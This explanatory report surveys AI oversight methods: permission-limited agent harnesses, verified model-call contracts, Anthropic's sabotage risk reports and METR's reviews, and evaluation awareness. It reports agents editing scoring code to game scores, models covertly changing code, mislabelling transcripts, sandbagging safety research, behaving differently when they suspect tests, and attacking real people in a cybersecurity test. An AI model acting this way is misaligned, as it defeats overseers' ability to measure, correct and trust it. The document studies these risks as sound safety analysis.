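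Developers can also give access to secrets and access to the network to different agents. Suppose one agent can read private code but has no network access, and a second can search the web but can't see the code. If the first sends the second a single message of exactly *k* bytes, at most 8*k* bits about the code can leave, however much the second agent sends. A 200-byte question could leak at most 1,600 bits. This holds only if the agents have no other channel, including the timing of messages. L3M doesn't yet enforce such a limit.

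### Review, and what the limits cost

L3M skips review for actions that it can undo or that a token limits in advance. An agent can therefore push code to an approved server without review, although nobody can reliably undo the push. A second model classifies other actions as safe or unsafe and may suggest an alternative. The agent can defend its request, change it or withdraw it. A person decides only if the two models still disagree, and L3M refuses the action by default if no person is present to decide.

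Eisenach and colleagues measured the cost on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which gives an agent a computer and tests the computer's final state. Every configuration used Claude Opus 5 and attempted each task three times.

| Configuration | Tasks solved at least once | Model calls per success | Tokens per success (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, no permission checks | 59.5% | 53.0 | 4.43 |
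| L3M with a command line, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 | 7.70 |
| L3M with a command line and review, disputes refused | 43.2% | 107.3 | 12.81 |
| L3M without a command line | 27.0% | 53.3 | 7.74 |
| L3M without a command line or agent-written programs | 24.3% | 41.5 | 6.17 |

The paper concludes that an agent can do about two thirds of the work without a command line. That holds for the number of tasks solved at least once, but successful attempts fell by nearly half, from 34 to 18. Agent-written programs, L3M's most distinctive feature, added only one solved task.

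Eisenach and colleagues attribute the gap between L3M and Claude Code to not having tuned their harness. That is probably much of the reason, but L3M's ordinary command line had no network access and Claude Code's did, so the limits may also have caused some of the gap.

Review added about 85% more model calls and 50% more tokens per attempt, with no clear effect on success. The models ended up treating about 90% of the reviewed commands as safe. They replaced about 6% with safer tools, withdrew 2%, and left only 2.4% in dispute for a person to settle. That saves a lot of human attention, but the experiment didn't measure how many harmful commands the reviewer would have caught. It also didn't test the security limits, and the evidence for those is the theorems.

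### SEVerA: a contract on every model call

L3M limits what a program can affect but not what answers it gives. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves properties of the answers. A user writes a specification, and a language model writes an agent program in Dafny. Dafny's verifier then checks the program against the specification. Verification is difficult because the program calls other models, whose outputs nobody can predict.

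SEVerA therefore attaches a contract to each call. Let *x* be the input and *y* the model's output. The contract consists of a condition Φ(x) on the input and a condition Ψ(x, y) on the output, and a program must be able to check Ψ for any particular output. Each call works as follows:

1. The model produces an output *y*.
2. If Ψ(x, y) holds, SEVerA returns *y*.
3. If not, SEVerA tells the model which parts of the contract failed and asks again, up to five attempts in all.
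4. If every attempt fails, SEVerA runs a simple fallback program that the Dafny verifier has already proved to meet the contract.

Let h_θ(x) be the value that the whole call returns when the model has weights θ. Then

if Φ(x) holds, Ψ(x, h_θ(x)) holds, for every *x* and every θ.

The returned value either passed the check or came from the fallback, and it satisfies Ψ in both cases. This proof does not depend on the weights, so developers can retrain the model without losing the guarantee.

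Suppose a call must return a number between 0.5 and 0.8, and a small neural network keeps producing 1.3. The fallback moves the number to the nearest allowed value, 0.8. In another task, a model must add annotations to a program so that a verifier can prove it correct. The contract forbids any other change, because models sometimes get past the verifier by altering the program. If every attempt breaks the contract, the fallback returns the original program. This fallback has the same role as the one in Simplex.

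Banerjee and colleagues compared SEVerA with a version that had no constraints:

| Test | Success without constraints | Violations without constraints | Success with SEVerA | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny (annotating programs) | 84.8% | 5.1% | 97.0% | 5.1% |
| DafnyBench (annotating programs) | 79.2% | 7.9% | 89.1% | 7.9% |
| τ²-bench retail (customer service) | 49.4% | 10.3% | 53.6% | 15.6% |
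| τ²-bench airline (customer service) | 44.7% | 25.5% | 52.6% | 21.6% |

SEVerA had no violations on any test. On grade-school mathematics problems, training the model raised SEVerA's accuracy from 53.2% to 66.0%, compared with 44.7% for the best earlier method of constraining outputs. In another test, SEVerA had to find formulas that fit data and obeyed known bounds. It found a verified program in 33 of 35 cases and returned nothing in the other two.

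The higher success rates are encouraging because the constraints could have lowered them. Banerjee and colleagues think ruling out shortcuts pushes the search toward better programs. But some of the differences are small, such as the improvement of about three conversations out of 38 on the airline test.

The fallback alone succeeded in at most 5.4% of cases on every test except DafnyBench, where some programs needed no annotations. An agent that always used the fallback would meet its specification but complete few tasks. Likewise, SEVerA broke no company policy on the airline test but still failed almost half the customers.

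The guarantee assumes that the user's axioms are true, that the supplied library functions meet their contracts, and that Dafny correctly translates the verified program into Python. It does not cover computing time or the number of model calls, which L3M limits with budgets.

### The fit to training pipelines

Permission limits are useful when an agent has to improve a score. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave small language models machine-learning tasks and let them edit the scoring code. The agents changed that code in about half of the ordinary runs. Scoring with a protected copy kept those edits from affecting the result. But in tests with scripted attacks, protecting the scoring code didn't stop an agent from training on the test data, so developers must restrict what an agent can read as well as what it can write.

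A laboratory could use a harness like L3M to keep the scoring code, the test data, the approval record and the log outside an agent's grant. The theorems need the same protection if the agent works on the harness itself. Eisenach and colleagues point out that a change that breaks a theorem won't build unless it also weakens the theorem's statement. Someone other than the agent must therefore control the specification and check which assumptions each new proof uses.

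Permissions could also have kept Anthropic's reward code from reading the model's reasoning, if the pipeline had stored that reasoning in files the code had no token for.

None of this prevents a harmful change that the agent has permission to make. Suppose an agent may edit the file that defines the training objective, and its edit gives too much weight to answers that users like and too little to accurate ones. L3M would allow the edit, because the agent used only its own tokens and left the scoring code and the approval record alone. A SEVerA contract could require every reward to lie between 0 and 1, but the bad objective could meet that requirement. To reject it, someone would have to write a check that distinguishes good objectives from bad ones.

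Isolating the training run doesn't solve this either. L3M can run a program with no network access and let it write only to a new output folder. But a training run has to write its trained weights to that folder, and those weights would carry the effects of a bad objective.

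## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews: judging the trained model

Even if every line of pipeline code is correct and every update approved, somebody still has to judge the trained model itself.

In its risk reports, Anthropic assesses its trained models and makes the case that they are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. Because nobody can yet prove that a large language model is safe, the case consists of tests, experience with earlier models and descriptions of safeguards. METR, an outside organization, reviews it.

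### From a pilot to regular reports

Anthropic began with a practice run in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the models in use that summer posed a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

For each way a model might do harm, Anthropic asked how much reassurance came from the model's limited capabilities, how much from its goals and values, and how much from the company's ability to detect and respond to dangerous behaviour. The evidence was strong against plans that need long, highly reliable work without detection, but weaker against one-off actions. This weakness matters for pipeline code because changing one line of reward code could be enough to affect a successor.

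In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR thought Anthropic might be overconfident in places but agreed that the models posed no significant sabotage risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February was the first under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk. It rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic planned to publish a new report every three to six months.

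It isn't clear what would happen if a report were unconvincing. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that version 3 dropped Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, an unconvincing report would inform Anthropic's decision but would not require it to slow down or stop.

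Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Staff were already using Model 2 heavily, including to write software and generate training data. An unsafe Model 2 could therefore have directly affected the next model before any customer used Model 2.

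### How a model could affect its successors

In February, Anthropic listed eight pathways from a misaligned model, meaning one with goals or tendencies its developers did not intend, to a catastrophe. Four of them concern later models:

- broad sandbagging on safety research, where a model deliberately does worse than it could;
- targeted sabotage of particular safety research;
- hidden weaknesses in code that would help a future misaligned model;
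- harmful changes to the training data of future models.

The other four are a model copying itself outside the company's control, a model running inside the company without authorisation, sabotage of research at other AI developers, and sabotage of decisions in major governments.

Code review and permission limits could catch some hidden weaknesses in code. Altered data is harder to address, since a proof about training code covers only how the code processes the data. Sandbagging on safety research might leave both the code and the data correct, but the successor would face weaker tests than it should.

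Anthropic thinks the likelihood of sabotage depends heavily on how people use the models. It would consider sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed all of the models' work, and highly plausible if models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight. By August, Claude led about a quarter of the company's measured research and development work but did none of it with full autonomy, which put Anthropic between these two cases.

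Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe related behaviour in simulations. In some scenarios leading models covertly changed code, and in others they mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. If a developer trained a successor model on such labels, the distortion could carry over to it. But the researchers built these scenarios to look for such failures, so they show that the behaviour is possible, not how often it would occur in ordinary work.

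### Evidence about the model and about the safeguards

A model could be safe because it has no harmful goals, because it lacks the ability to carry them out, or because safeguards would stop it. Anthropic's August argument uses all three and consists of eight claims:

| Claim | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | the model's abilities |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | the model's behaviour |
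| 3. Unknown, severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely | the model's goals |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment in particular contexts is low | the model's behaviour |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to limit catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | safeguards |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to limit catastrophic harm from unknown misalignment across most situations | safeguards |
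| 7. Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat | the analysis |
| 8. The risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned is low | people |

The safeguards are weakest in the sixth claim. Anthropic uses Claude to review code and monitor other agents, and a model that has harmful goals in most situations might also misbehave in those roles. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third claim, that such a model is very unlikely to exist without Anthropic knowing.

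Anthropic supports the third claim with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to train bad behaviour, an examination of the current models' training, and an alignment assessment, which tests the finished model for harmful tendencies. It says that each kind of evidence makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that the four together make it "very unlikely". The stronger combined conclusion is reasonable if the four can fail for different reasons.

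The alignment assessment is useful only if a misaligned model would often fail it. Suppose somebody starts with a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and suppose a well-aligned model always passes. If a misaligned model passes with probability *q*, the chance of misalignment after a pass is

0.2*q* / (0.2*q* + 0.8).

If *q* is 20%, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment from 20% to about 5%. If the model usually recognises the test and behaves well, so that *q* is 80%, a pass lowers it only to about 17%. The test result is the same in both cases, and the developer cannot directly measure *q* for a kind of misalignment that nobody has found.

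Evidence about safeguards has a similar weakness. In April 2026, three days after publishing its risk assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its testers had tried to defeat only one key component of the monitoring system. Even if a component withstands such a test, the system can still fail, for example if an action never reaches that component.

The August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. The review may catch mistakes in the text, but it is weak evidence that the conclusion is right, because a misaligned Claude would have a reason to approve the assessment.

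### METR agreed with the rating but not with the argument

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or alignment training.

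They also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

An argument from limited capabilities can be made without knowing the model's goals, because a model that cannot carry out a long plan without mistakes is unlikely to succeed at covert sabotage whatever its goals are. But the argument gets weaker as models become more capable. Developers would then need evidence about goals or safeguards instead, and METR found that evidence inadequate.

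It may not last long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered a different section of the same report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. SiliconANGLE describes that threshold as progress at twice the pace it had before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic had concluded, with less confidence than before, that its models had not reached the threshold.

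In May, METR (2026) had already judged that the equivalent section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

### How much the reviewers could see

The October review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. After Anthropic commented, METR made minor wording changes and improved some of its methodology, but kept all its conclusions.

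METR used more of its own evidence when it reviewed Opus 4.6 earlier in the year. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on that model, dated February 11 and March 3. It also drew on METR's measurement of how long a software task the model could complete and on early results from unreleased tests. Such measurements are a partial check on the claim about capabilities, because they don't depend on the developer's tests.

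METR's access has since improved. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

Anthropic can still redact confidential information, and it did so extensively in METR's assessment of its AI research. It said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it. Publishing everything would therefore not have settled the question, though other experts could have tried to interpret the evidence themselves.

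### What a proof about weights can establish

Formal methods can prove some things about a trained network directly. The usual theorem covers a defined region of inputs *X* and a set of acceptable outputs *Y*:

f_θ(x) is in *Y* for every *x* in *X*,

where f_θ is the network with weights θ. The region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so no amount of ordinary testing could cover it.

One simple method works out the smallest and largest value that each part of the network could produce. Take a tiny network with inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ and output

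y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂).

Suppose *x*₁ can be anything from 1 to 2 and *x*₂ anything from 0 to 1, and the output must never exceed 2.5.

| Range of *x*₁ | First term | Second term | Calculated range of *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 3 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 2.5 | 0 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 2.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 | 0.5 to 2 | −0.5 to 2.5 |

The bounds in the first row don't prove the limit, although the network's output stays within it. The method pairs the largest first term with the smallest second term, and no single input produces both. Splitting the range of *x*₁ in half tightens the bounds, and the results for the two halves together prove that the output never exceeds 2.5, compared with a true maximum of 2.

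The computation needed for splitting grows quickly. Halving every input range gives 4 regions for two inputs, 32 for five, and more than a million for 20. Modern tools use tighter bounds and more careful splitting, but they still scale poorly to larger networks and input regions.

In a classic success from 2017, researchers at Stanford University proved properties of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs, such as distance and speed, and about 13,000 weights. The proofs cover large regions of inputs. One shows that the network's score for "no conflict" stays below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

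These networks were still among the benchmarks at the 2025 Verification of Neural Networks Competition, an annual contest between verification tools. One of the largest benchmark networks was VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. A typical property for an image classifier is that its answer stays the same when certain pixels change slightly. Scrivens's 2026 distance-based gate had a calculated safety margin only for its 240-parameter robot controller.

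The tools in an earlier section verified the execution plan of Llama-3.1-405B, which has about 3,000 times as many weights as VGG-16. They could work at that size because their proofs do not have to cover what the weights do. A proof about the weights would also have to be redone after every update, since it applies only to particular values of θ.

### Why nobody can write the theorem for oversight

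Better tools might eventually handle much larger networks, but somebody would still have to define *X* and *Y*. To verify that "the model does not undermine oversight", *X* would have to include any conversation, file or tool result the model might encounter, rather than a small region around a known example.

*Y* is harder still. Suppose an agent edits the program that picks which flagged transcripts go to a human reviewer. Depending on which transcripts arrive later, the same edit could help the reviewers by removing duplicates, or it could remove the only transcripts that reveal a fault. A list of forbidden outputs would therefore not separate the two cases.

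Sandbagging is even harder, because each piece of work might look acceptable. To show that a model did worse than it could, the developer has to know what it would have produced if it had tried. That requires a comparison with a run that didn't happen, which can't be expressed as a limit on a single output.

Developers can specify narrower rules, such as "the agent never issues the command that stops the monitor". But a permission limit can enforce that rule by refusing the command, without any proof about the weights. A proof about the model is most needed when the model misuses a permission it needs for its work, and these cases are also the hardest to define.

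### Testing a model that suspects a test

Without such a theorem, developers rely on testing the model's behavior. These tests are good evidence only if the model behaves similarly outside them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering the possibility does not mean believing it, and a model that believes it may still behave normally. But the developer can be fairly confident in only a small share of cases that the model was not reacting to a test.

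Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 test cases but mentions being tested in 960 of them. If all 1,000 were a fair sample of its ordinary behaviour, its true rate of bad behaviour would be below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If only the other 40 counted, that limit would rise to about 7%. Even 7% may be too low, because the model may suspect a test without saying so, and the cases in which it has no suspicion may be unusually simple.

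With its own figures, Anthropic tries to measure something closer to an effect on behaviour. In its assessment of Mythos 5.2, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and another model scored each test transcript. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts, the score indicated that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

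This percentage does not show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing little or no estimate of either. The criticism seems right, because a developer cannot correct a test result for suspicion without knowing how much suspicion changed it. A model that becomes slightly more polite when it suspects a test is much less worrying than one that stops sabotaging code.

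A model may also behave badly because it thinks a real situation is simulated. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

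Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has written that the situation is simulated. If a developer writing a risk report discounted every failure for that reason, it could discount most of the evidence against its own model. Anthropic initially told Congress in a letter that its hacking incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retracted that position, according to Calvin's list of complaints in Mowshowitz, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better.

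### Monitors that read what the model is doing

Monitoring during use avoids part of this problem, since the model is then doing real work. Developers commonly have one language model read another's actions and written reasoning, but a monitor can do little if that evidence becomes less informative. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how the conditions that oversight depends on might weaken. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored were weakening, some faster than expected. Training that exposes written reasoning to the reward code, as Anthropic's did by accident, could weaken them further.

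Interpretability research provides another source of evidence, the numbers a network computes as it runs. Anthropic used these numbers in its assessment of Mythos 5.2 to look for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. A monitor could look for signs of both suspicion and deception during real work, even when neither appears in what the model writes.

But developers would be unwise to rely on such a monitor alone, because its tools can miss things and it is hard to measure how much they miss. Researchers can train a model to have a particular hidden goal and check whether the tool finds it, but a goal that arose by accident might look different inside the network. So if the tool finds nothing in a new model, the developer can't tell whether the model has no hidden goal or the tool missed it.
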